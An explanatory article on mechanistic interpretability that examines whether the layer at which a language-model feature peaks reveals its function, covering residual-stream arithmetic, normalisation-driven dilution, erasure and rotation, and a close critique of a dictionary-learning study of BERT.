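# Cross-layer activation trajectories as evidence of what a representation is for

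## What an activation trajectory is, and what it is supposed to show

An activation trajectory is a curve showing how strongly a language model represents one property of its input at each layer. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. Many of these curves rise, peak and then fade, and researchers have taken the position of the peak as a clue to what the model uses the representation for.

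An early example comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a feature for the verb "left" ("he left the country") that is strongest in early layers, and a feature for repeated stretches of text that is strongest in late ones. They concluded that BERT determines word senses in its early layers and detects long-range patterns in its late ones. Whether the curves support this conclusion depends on what they measure, and researchers have plotted several different quantities against depth.

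### Layers, the residual stream and features

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. BERT's base version has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer contains an attention block, which carries information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model needs attention to distinguish word senses. For example, the starting vector for "left" is the same whether the text is about a departure or a hand, and only information from neighbouring tokens can separate the two.

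Each block adds its output to the vector that it received. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. Write h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for what the attention block adds there and m(ℓ) for what the MLP block adds. Then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the blocks up to that depth have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the equation in this form, leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way. After the last layer an output matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's prediction comes from those scores.

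The term "feature" has no single agreed definition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the common one, a human-interpretable property of the input. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and make a causal difference to how the model handles it. In practice, most researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If φ is a vector of length one along that direction, the dot product φ·h(ℓ) gives the strength of the feature at layer ℓ. The assumption behind this, the linear representation hypothesis, has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution that although researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, the model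 may represent refusal in other ways too, at other layers and in other components. A curve drawn from a single direction could miss these other representations.

A further complication is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent many more features than their vectors have dimensions. If so, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. A reading along one direction then also picks up other features, and a small bump in a trajectory may come from one of them. For example, if two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature with a strength of 50 along the first adds 5 to the reading along the second, even when the second feature is absent.

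The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions trained so that a weighted sum of only a few of them approximates any given activation. A sparse autoencoder is such a dictionary for the activations of one layer. For each token, it assigns each direction, or feature, a coefficient that is usually zero and serves as the measure of the feature's strength.

### Four curves under one name

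A trajectory is a function s(ℓ) that gives the strength of a feature at layer ℓ, and its peak layer is the layer where s(ℓ) is greatest. This definition does not specify how to measure strength, and the literature uses at least four different measures.

One kind of activation trajectory tracks the coefficient of a fixed direction across layers. Yun and colleagues trained a single dictionary on activations from all of BERT's layers, so each feature has the same direction at every layer. Their trajectory for a feature is the average of its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer.

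Other researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder at each layer and then match features across layers. The features are in a different order in each autoencoder, so researchers need a way to decide which feature at layer 12 corresponds to a given feature at layer 11. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) describes a way to do this using only the autoencoders' weights. The quality of the match depends on how sparse the autoencoders are, and accurate matching becomes harder once more than about 100 features are active at a time. The resulting trajectory combines the activations of several features, so one bad match in the middle can make the rest of it track something different.

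The decoder norm profile comes from a dictionary that covers several layers. A crosscoder, the best-known type, has one set of features shared across layers, but each feature has a separate output vector for each layer. The lengths of those vectors form the feature's profile. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and found that most features peak at a particular layer and decay on both sides, some abruptly, many slowly. The profile depends only on the dictionary's trained weights, so each feature has a single profile, whatever text the model is processing.

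Finally, one can plot the score that a lens gives to a token at each layer. A lens maps an intermediate activation to scores over the vocabulary, so the curve might show how the score of "Paris" changes. There is no obvious way to draw such a curve for a property that no single token expresses, such as the presence of a repeated passage.

These measures can disagree about the same activations, most simply because a feature's direction can change between layers. Suppose that the direction turns by 60 degrees between layer 4 and layer 8 while the length of the feature's contribution stays the same. The coefficient along the original direction falls by half, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and the trajectory appears to fade. A decoder norm profile for the same feature would be flat. Lindsey and colleagues found that most directions are much more stable across layers than chance would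 predict but still drift substantially, even over layers where the norm stays high. They trace the disagreement between the measures to what counts as the same feature, which Yun and colleagues identify by its direction and a crosscoder identifies by the text on which it is active.

Two measures of how widely a feature spreads across layers can also disagree within one dictionary. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers and gave each feature two scores for its spread, both running from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). One score used the decoder norms. The other measured how much the feature's activation changed when they blanked out the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, the average score was above 7 by decoder norms and about 2 by the blanking test, so the typical feature's decoder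 norms span the network while its activation depends on a couple of layers. Their modified crosscoder, trained on another small model, contains a digit detector that scores 5.8 by decoder norms and 1.0 by the blanking test.

Different lenses can also produce different curves from the same activations. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may represent "Texas" before "Austin". The Jacobian lens reads an activation by its average effect on the final layer. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the developers of the Jacobian lens argue that the older tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps like "Texas". Researchers train the tuned lens to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer too early. A curve for "Texas" could therefore have a clear peak under the Jacobian lens and hardly any under the tuned lens.

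Even with the measure fixed, a trajectory depends on the text used to compute it. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder on all layers of several models and expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, for a single token, they often found a feature active at only one layer, and that layer changed from token to token. The spread of a feature's activity over layers, measured as variance, was about a hundred times greater for many tokens pooled together than for a single token. A broad, smooth hump in an averaged trajectory may therefore come from many narrow spikes at different depths and describe no individual token.

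### Input role and output role

Apart from its strength, a feature has an input role, which is what activates it, and an output role, which is what its activity causes. The two can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Someone who looked only at those sentences would call it a business feature, but amplifying it moved the model's output towards war. The two roles make sense together, since the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

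Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this distinction in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They applied the model's output matrix to each feature's direction to find the tokens it favours. A feature has a high input score if those tokens are also the ones that activate it, and a high output score if amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce them. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2, Google's open model, was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had a low input score and a high output score, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

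Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features per layer and found high input scores in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both. The two scores are therefore least informative in the middle of the network, where many trajectories peak.

A strength curve is mostly evidence about the input role. The "left" feature is active on the verb and inactive on the adjective, which establishes what it responds to. The claim that BERT uses the feature to settle the sense of the word is about the output role and needs separate support. Ferrando and colleagues make the same point about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a layer's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

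Output role is also hard to compare across layers, because a plot of features' "use" against depth can rise or fall depending on which effect is measured. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single word and measured both the drop in that word's output score and the disturbance to later layers. In the smaller Gemma-2 model, deletions in the last quarter of the network lowered the word's output score thirteen to thirty times as much as deletions in the first quarter, depending on the dictionary. But the early deletions disturbed later layers roughly seven to sixteen times as much as the late ones did.

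### From the shape of the curve to a function

Set out in full, the inference from a peak layer to a function rests on three premises.

1. The measure tracks one and the same feature at every depth, so that a rise or fall in the curve is a change in that feature.
2. Strength reflects use: the model relies on the feature most at or near the layers where it is strongest.
3. Depth of use goes with kind of function: different depths do different kinds of work, regularly enough that the depth reveals the work.

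If all these assumptions hold, a peak at layer 2 means that the model uses the feature around layer 2, for whatever processing happens there. If any assumption fails, the conclusion is unsupported, though it may still be true.

The four measures use different criteria for what stays the same across layers: a shared direction, a successful match, activity on the same texts, or a word in the vocabulary. Meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a direction that represents the verb "left" at layer 4 could represent something else at layer 11.

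The premise about use seems the most open to doubt. Suppose a model works out the sense of "left" at layer 3, carries the result forward unchanged, and uses it at layer 10 to determine who departed when processing a later token. The curve might peak anywhere between those layers, depending on what other blocks add. Lindsey and colleagues raise a related doubt about gradual rises. When a feature seems to form over several layers, those layers may compute it jointly, or one layer may compute it fully and the next amplify it. They think that telling these cases apart would require analyzing the circuit, meaning the particular components that compute the feature.

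The link between a feature's depth and the kind of work it does has better support, at least in outline. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes early features as mostly low-level, often tied to the characters of a word, and later ones as more abstract and more involved in guiding behaviour. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on an unusually large share of tokens. They found structural features in the early layers, semantic ones in the middle and output-oriented ones at the end. But the pattern varies with the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) report that semantic features follow a U-shape over depth in models that use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the output, and a forked pattern in models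 that use two separate matrices.

This evidence also does not establish the original conclusion. The studies find that features shift across the layers from being close to the input to being close to the output. A network could show this pattern without also separating, by layer, the features that settle a word's sense from those that track a repeated passage. The studies also compare populations of features at different layers, and do not follow a single feature through the network to test whether the layer where it peaks indicates its purpose.

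How much this matters depends on the strength of the claim. On a strong version, a researcher could tell what a feature is for from its trajectory alone. On a weak version, the trajectory only makes some functions more or less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of a model's features help to settle word senses, and that an early peak is three times as common among them as among the rest. An early peak then raises the probability that a feature belongs to this group from 30 to about 56 per cent. That helps in deciding which features to examine first, but a researcher who assigned every early-peaking feature to the group would be wrong about more than four in ten of them.

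The strong version needs the three premises to hold for nearly every feature, while the weak one needs them only as tendencies. Yun and colleagues lean towards the strong version when they sort features into low, middle and high levels by peak location, but they concede that middle- and high-level curves look alike and that they had to tell those features apart by hand. A few well-understood features that peak at the wrong depth would refute the strong version. Refuting the weak one would require a count over many features whose functions researchers had established without looking at the curves.

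## What the arithmetic of the residual stream implies about rising and fading strength

The update equation limits how a strength curve can change. Taking the dot product of each term with a feature's direction φ gives

φ·h(ℓ) = φ·h(ℓ−1) + φ·a(ℓ) + φ·m(ℓ)

so the feature's raw coefficient changes at layer ℓ only by what the attention and MLP blocks add along φ there. If they add nothing along φ, the coefficient stays where it was. A component that enters the stream at layer 3 is still there at layer 30 unless some block removes it, and this holds whether or not any later block responds to it. Persistence is the default, so the fact that a feature is still present says little about whether the model still needs it.

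### Persistence without use

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives a clear example in two-layer transformers that sort sequences. The output of the first attention block goes into the first MLP block and also stays in the stream. The researchers deleted this output from the stream just after the MLP had received it. With a few exceptions, the networks' decisions did not depend on the output remaining in the stream. So in most of these networks, a feature of that output could stay equally strong through the second layer even though the model no longer used it.

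Something similar seems to happen in much larger models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) replaced the stream at one token position and one layer with an uninformative average, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer changed. On an arithmetic prompt in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and replacements in the second half had little effect. This suggests that whatever those positions still contained contributed little to the answer, although later layers can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so a small effect is weaker evidence than a large one. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models used more of their layers on the same test.

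Addition also makes curves smooth. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to everything before it. The streams after 20 and after 30 layers then have a cosine of √(20/30), or about 0.82, even though each of the ten layers in between added something new. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) turned this into a measure that compares the streams at all pairs of layers. It ranges from 1, when all layers are alike, to the number of layers L, when they are unrelated. For right-angled updates it equals 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 however deep the network is. Of the sixteen models they measured, those with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Most models scored below the right-angled reference, largely because their updates are correlated, and Gahtan and colleagues warn against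 concluding that the layers go unused.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found the same continuity in single coordinates of the stream. Adding vectors up should therefore produce a roughly broad, gentle rise and fall in a feature's strength, so this shape is poor evidence that many layers are acting on the feature.

### Why an untouched component shrinks

Most current models normalise the stream before each block, an arrangement called pre-norm. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, only divides by the root mean square. Either way, the block receives a vector of roughly fixed length, in which the size of each component is proportional to its share of the stream. A feature's share is its relative strength, φ·h(ℓ)/‖h(ℓ)‖, where ‖h(ℓ)‖ is the norm, or length,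 of the stream.

For example, if a layer adds a component of size 6 along φ and brings the stream's norm to 30, the component's relative strength is 0.20. If later layers add only vectors at right angles to φ until the norm reaches 120, the component still has size 6, but its relative strength is now 0.05. A plot of relative strength would peak at the layer that added the component and then fall by three quarters, while a plot of the raw coefficient would stay level from then on. Neither plot depends on where the model uses the feature.

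Later blocks would have to add another 18 along φ to keep the relative strength at 0.20. A flat curve of relative strength is therefore evidence that the model keeps reinforcing the feature, whereas the raw coefficient can stay flat without any reinforcement.

Dilution affects the model's computation as well as the plotted trajectory. At the later layer, a neuron that responds to φ receives a quarter of the input it would have received earlier, unless its weights are four times as large. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) gives this as a reason to redesign the stream, since features from early layers can become hard for later ones to retrieve.

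BERT instead normalises after each block. It adds the block's output to the stream, and the normalised sum becomes the new stream, so the raw coefficient shrinks too. Suppose, again hypothetically, that each of BERT's 24 blocks (12 attention, 12 MLP) adds a vector half as long as the stream and at right angles to it. Restoring the original length multiplies every existing component by 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. After 24 blocks, an untouched component has about 7 per cent of its original size. BERT's learned scaling factors differ between coordinates and would change this figure, but a falling coefficient in BERT doesn't by itself mean that any block removed the feature.

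Even for pre-norm models, a dictionary can build dilution into the measurement. Lawson and colleagues standardised the activation vectors before encoding them, and by default their autoencoder kept only the 32 largest coefficients. A feature can drop out of the top 32 without changing, because others have grown. This may partly explain why they so often found a feature active at only one layer for a given token. Features changing direction could also explain it, but the result was much the same when they first used a tuned lens to map each layer's activations towards the final layer's coordinates.

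### How fast the stream grows

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a baseline calculation. If L outputs are independent and each has length one, the squared norm of their sum is L on average, so the norm is about √L. Each output's length relative to the sum therefore falls as 1/√L, and a new output needs a length of about √L to overwrite what is already there.

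Real updates need not be independent. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that early in training, block outputs tend to point the same way as the original token vector, which makes growth closer to linear. Only updates that consistently point against the stream would stop the growth. A model could offset dilution by making its later outputs larger, but with normalised inputs this requires larger weights, and weight decay, a standard training penalty, discourages them.

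In a 2023 study, researchers measured the growth of the residual stream's norm in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm rose by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. Lawson and colleagues also found that the mean norm rises with depth in the models they studied.

For newer models, Csordás and colleagues compared the stream's norm with the size of each layer's output in Llama 3.1, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and in three sizes of Qwen 3. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the stream grew quickly and the outputs grew more slowly. The ratio of each layer's output to the stream was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. In Qwen 3, the later layers' outputs stayed larger relative to the stream. The 32-billion-parameter version was an exception to the pattern, with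 early layers contributing less than late ones. Dilution is therefore common, but its rate varies by model, so no single correction factor works for all of them.

The first token needs separate treatment. Gahtan and colleagues report that its norm spikes to 310 times the usual level at layer 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and to 11 times at layer 7 in Gemma 3 12B. An average that includes this token could show relative strength dipping and then recovering, even if that happens at no other token.

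Changes in the norm can also serve a function in the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with large weights and almost no direct effect on any token's score. Fixing its activation at higher values raised the norm dramatically, and the final normalisation then compressed the scores. The model became less certain, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. Such an "entropy neuron" lowers the relative strength of nearly all features at once without reducing their raw strength.

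### Models without a plain sum

Some recent models have dropped the fixed sum. In Attention Residuals, the input to layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = α(ℓ,0)·v(0) + α(ℓ,1)·v(1) + … + α(ℓ,ℓ−1)·v(ℓ−1)

where v(0) is the token vector, the other v(i) are the earlier layers' outputs, and the weights α are positive and add up to one. The model computes new weights for every layer and token. In the standard stream, as *Depth Memory* (2026) notes, every earlier layer has the same weight. As Kimi (2026) announced, the 2.8-trillion-parameter open model Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals.

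In such a model, a layer's output no longer persists by default. The output of layer 3 might have a weight of 0.3 at layer 10, 0.01 at layer 11 and 0.2 at layer 20, so a feature could fade and return without any block adding or removing it. The weights are then useful evidence, because they show how much of an old output each layer takes in. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a compromise in which outputs add up as usual within groups of four transformer layers, so an old component still persists within a group, and the weighting applies to completed groups and the current partial sum.

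### Erasure

A feature can also fade because a component removes it. An MLP neuron responds to one direction in the stream and adds a multiple of another. If the two directions are opposite, the neuron cancels the feature that activated it. An attention head can do the same by adding a vector that points against φ.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared the input and output directions of all MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, expecting each neuron's output to line up best with the inputs of neurons a few layers later. For most layers, the best match was in the same layer, and many neurons' outputs matched their own inputs, with either the same sign or the opposite one. He called those with the same sign "preserve" neurons and those with the opposite sign "erase" neurons, and suggested that old results have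 to be removed from the residual stream to make room because its width is limited.

Kearney then ran text through a few of these neurons in layer 1 of GPT-2. Adding an erase neuron's output drew the values along its input direction together and towards zero, and left them much less correlated with the original values. Preserve neurons spread the values out. Without a preserve neuron, the rest of the MLP block no longer reinforced the feature, and in some cases worked against it. A plateau in the raw coefficient can therefore mean either that nothing is changing the component or that a neuron keeps restoring it. But he examined only a handful of neurons, from a layer he chose because it seemed to have the most neurons of these kinds.

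Evidence from newer architectures covers far more neurons but comes from weights alone. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified the neurons of twelve models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. These models have gated neurons, which respond to two directions and multiply the results. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons had an output direction close to one of their input directions or to its opposite, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. Most of these neurons strengthen what they detect. Neurons that weaken what they detect appear mainly in the last few layers, whereas in GPT-2 they are mostly in the early ones.

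A neuron's weights also don't always determine whether it strengthens or weakens a direction in a particular case. One neuron that Gerstner and Schütze classed as depleting the direction for "again" strengthened it in some contexts where "again" was a plausible next word. They had not yet run ablations to test what the neurons in each class do.

Measurements of whole layers appear to give the opposite result. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it joins. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing what is already in the stream, and a positive one suggests that it is strengthening it. The cosine was positive in the early layers, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and then turned positive again around the middle. Both results can hold because the neuron study compares each neuron with its own input, while a layer's output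 also includes attention and the cosine mainly reflects the largest components of the stream. Neither result shows whether a layer erases a particular feature. Testing that requires projecting the layer's output onto the feature's direction.

Normalisation makes exact erasure difficult. Figliolia and Millidge observe that a pre-norm block has no access to the stream's norm before normalisation, so it can match its output to that norm only on average. Suppose an erase neuron is tuned to tokens where the norm is 60 and the feature's relative strength is 0.1. It adds −6 along φ, which cancels the component exactly. At the same relative strength, the neuron still adds −6, but the component is 8 where the norm is 80, which leaves 2, and 4 where the norm is 40, which leaves −2. Erasure may therefore leave a residue or push the coefficient below zero, so a curve that stops short of zero is still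 compatible with erasure.

### Rotation and copying

A feature can fade along one direction because the model now represents it along another. To move a component of size 6 from direction φ to a perpendicular direction ψ, a layer must add −6 along φ and +6 along ψ, a vector of length about 8.5. It could instead add only the +6 along ψ and leave the old component unchanged while the rest of the residual stream grows. Relative to the stream, the component along φ shrinks abruptly in the first case and gradually in the second, but in both cases the feature stays available to later layers.

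In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found both erasure and rotation in the early layers of a twelve-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. The first two layers remove the input token from its original direction and store it along others. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. The middle layers preserved the coordinates of vectors well enough for an arbitrary direction to connect two artificial neurons at different layers. Passive persistence is therefore a reasonable first guess for the middle layers of this model but a poor one for the early layers, where a peak in strength could reflect a change of coordinates that every token undergoes.

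Oskin also found that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives. If that function maps a component along φ to another vector, it does so whenever φ is present, regardless of what the model is about to predict. Some bends in a strength curve may therefore come from this fixed mapping and have no connection to the feature's meaning.

Copying by attention differs from rotation because it doesn't change the original. In "he left the country", an attention head at layer 10 could add the sense of "left" to the stream at "country". This would not affect the curve at "left" at that layer, since the equation for the stream at "left" has no term for what attention copies from it to other positions. The curve at "country" would rise at layer 10, although the model had computed the sense much earlier. An average over all positions combines the two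 curves and could show a second rise.

In Qwen 3 32B, Csordás and colleagues found that little information moves between positions until around layer 40, and that a single layer transfers most of the features. If an early layer computes a feature and that layer transfers it, the transfer would be the most consequential event for the feature, but it would not change the curve at the original position.

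The table lists the possibilities. "Raw" means the coefficient along a fixed direction in a pre-norm model with an ordinary residual stream, and "relative" means that coefficient divided by the norm.

| Shape of curve | Possible causes | Measurement that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise | An MLP block computes the feature; attention copies it from another position | Project each block's output onto φ, then block the head's access to the earlier position |
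| Gradual rise | Several layers build the feature; one layer computes it and others amplify it; the norm falls (relative only) | Plot raw and relative strength together, then remove the layers' contributions one at a time |
| Plateau, raw | Nothing touches the component; preserve neurons offset interference | Check whether the separate contributions along φ are all near zero or cancel out |
| Plateau, relative | Blocks reinforce the feature as the stream grows; the norm itself is level | Plot the norm, and add up the contributions along φ |
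| Gradual fade, relative | Other components dilute it; blocks erase it little by little | Plot the raw coefficient: dilution leaves it level, erasure lowers it |
| Fade, raw | A neuron or head erases the feature; the model rotates it into another direction | Train a new probe at the later layer: it can recover a rotated feature, but not one that is gone from the stream |
| Fall in nearly all features at once, relative | The norm jumps, for example through an entropy neuron | Compare the fall with the change in the norm |
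| No change at one position while the model uses the feature | Attention copies the feature to a later position | Plot the feature at every position, and replace the original position's stream before and after the suspected layer |

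## Strength curves in BERT: the study that linked peak depth to function

The idea that an early peak marks a word-sense feature and a late peak a long-range one comes from Yun and colleagues' study of BERT. They wanted an alternative to probes, which can only test for properties a researcher has already thought of. A dictionary is learned without labels, so it might reveal patterns nobody expected, and plotting each feature's strength across layers might show where in the network the pattern arises.

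### One dictionary for every layer

Because each transformer block adds to the vector it receives, Yun and colleagues expected the vector at any layer to be a sum of pieces from that layer and the ones below. They therefore trained a single dictionary on vectors from different depths of a 12-layer BERT. It approximates a vector x as

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

where each φ is a fixed direction, which they call a transformer factor, and each α is a coefficient that is either zero or positive. To find the coefficients for a given x, they minimised

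‖x − (α₁φ₁ + … + αₘφₘ)‖² + λ(α₁ + … + αₘ)

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. They set λ, which controls the balance between the two, to 0.27 after trying values from 0.03 to 3. During training they alternated between solving for the coefficients and adjusting the directions, and gave less weight to frequent words such as "the". According to credwood's informal note on the method, *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, they used vectors from every other layer, so the position of a peak is uncertain by about a layer either way.

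Yun and colleagues define a factor's importance score at a layer as the average of its 1,000 largest coefficients there, each from a different stretch of text. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how much the factor matters to BERT's predictions. It also doesn't measure how often the factor is active, since a factor that responds to 1,000 tokens can have the same score as one that responds to 100,000.

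The curves were smooth and had two main shapes. Some peak in the early layers and slowly decline, while others climb slowly and peak late. Yun and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, in which the model carries an early feature through to the end but its weight shrinks as other features join it. This is plausible because BERT's normalisation would shrink an untouched component in the same way. If they are right, a fading feature may still be in use. They also plotted the same score for the raw coordinates of BERT's vectors and found no particular pattern, which suggests that averaging the largest values does not by itself produce the two shapes.

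### Word senses

Yun and colleagues report that factors with early peaks "usually" correspond to one meaning of a word, although they give no count. Their main example is factor 30, the "left" feature. At layer 0, before any transformer layer has acted, the tokens that activate it most are "left" in several senses, including a left hand, a left halfback and a man who left his family. By layer 2 most of these tokens are the verb, and by layer 4 all are.

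They checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts in which people have marked the part of speech of every word. At layer 0 the factor's average coefficient was the same for "left" as a verb and for its other uses. A gap opened at layer 2 and widened at layer 4, where the coefficient alone nearly separated the two groups. A logistic regression on it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 per cent. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger 94.1. The comparison favours the regression, which only had to find a cut-off for one word, whereas the taggers have to label any word. The test is still the best evidence in the study, because the labels came from outside the study and the researchers applied them at several layers.

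However, the corpus test concerns parts of speech, which are coarser than senses. Yun and colleagues describe factor 30 as "leaving, exiting", but three of their fifteen layer-4 examples use the verb differently: a man left everything to his son, an author left a story unfinished, and a government left thousands unemployed. Factor 33 matches its description even less closely. They describe it as the noun "light", the thing that makes objects visible, but one of its top three examples is a light brown car, which they call a rare exception. The longer list in the appendix also includes a light-industrial building and two mentions of a toy company called Early Light.

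The evidence for early disambiguation comes from comparing "left" as a verb with its other uses at layers 0, 2 and 4. The importance curve would not have revealed this disambiguation, because the 1,000 largest coefficients at layer 0 include those for adjectives and nouns. The curve therefore first measures the word "left" in general and only later measures the verb.

This suggests another explanation for the early peaks. BERT's stream begins as little more than the token's identity, so any factor tied to a single word should be strong early on, whether or not the word is ambiguous. If a factor for a word with only one sense also peaks early, then an early peak indicates closeness to a particular word rather than disambiguation. Yun and colleagues did not make this comparison. Factor 47, which they class as low-level, responds to trees, fruit and other plants, so it has no single word to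 disambiguate.

### Sentence patterns

Factors in the second class respond to patterns within a phrase or sentence. For ten of them, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest activations at each of four layers and calculated the percentage that fit the factor's pattern.

| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Unit conversion in brackets | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
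| 42 | Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 86 | Football season written as two years | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| 102 | African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | Person introduced by name and career | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 184 | Institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| 193 | Span of years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
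| 195 | List of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | US place as "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

Factor 13 is the clearest case of a pattern that forms late. At layer 4, its strongest activations are on numbers in brackets, such as a journal's issue number. At layer 6, they are on film credits with nested brackets. They shift to unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)" only at layer 8. Yun and colleagues see the earlier responses as sub-structures from which the full pattern develops.

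Most of the other factors don't behave like this. Factors 42, 102 and 193 are above 90 per cent at layer 4, where factor 30 also becomes selective, and eight of the ten are above 90 per cent by layer 6. The study assigns factors to this class when their curves peak after layer 6. Most of these factors therefore become selective before they are strongest, so their peaks cannot mark where the model first recognises the pattern. African names and spans of years appear to take no longer to recognise than the verb "left". The percentages cover only the strongest activations, so weaker ones may become selective later.

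Yun and colleagues tested one of the sentence-level factors, factor 35, on edited text. This factor responds to runs of adjectives, and its coefficient at layer 8 was 9.5 on a review calling an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". Replacing the adjectives with other positive ones lowered the coefficient to 9.2, with negative ones to 8.2, and with neutral ones ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") to 6.2. Deleting the first three adjectives lowered it to 7.8, and an unrelated sentence gave 0.

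They take these numbers as confirmation, and the factor clearly responds to something in the pattern. But the neutral version scores lower than the shortened one, even though it has a longer run of adjectives. The factor may therefore respond partly to the language of praise and criticism, which would fit with its strongest examples coming from reviews. Editing the text revealed this complication, which a list of top examples would not have shown.

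### Long-range patterns and LIME

The third class covers patterns that extend over a long stretch of text. To see which words such a factor depends on, Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a response. They made many copies of a passage, replaced random tokens in each copy with an "unknown" token, and recorded the factor's coefficient at one fixed position. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

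g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_T z_T

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, and z for a given token is 1 in copies that keep it and 0 in copies that hide it. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. A large positive weight w means that hiding the token tends to lower the coefficient. If tokens far from the measured position have large weights, the factor probably depends on distant text.

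The main example is factor 297, which they call a "repetitive pattern detector". In one of its top passages, the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" appears twice, and in another, a phrase about airline passengers appears three times. They suggest that the model checks at layer 10 for nearly identical vectors, whatever the vectors represent. A natural comparison is with induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text. Another factor, 322, responds to the openings of biographies, and LIME gives high weights to names, birth dates, relatives and careers.

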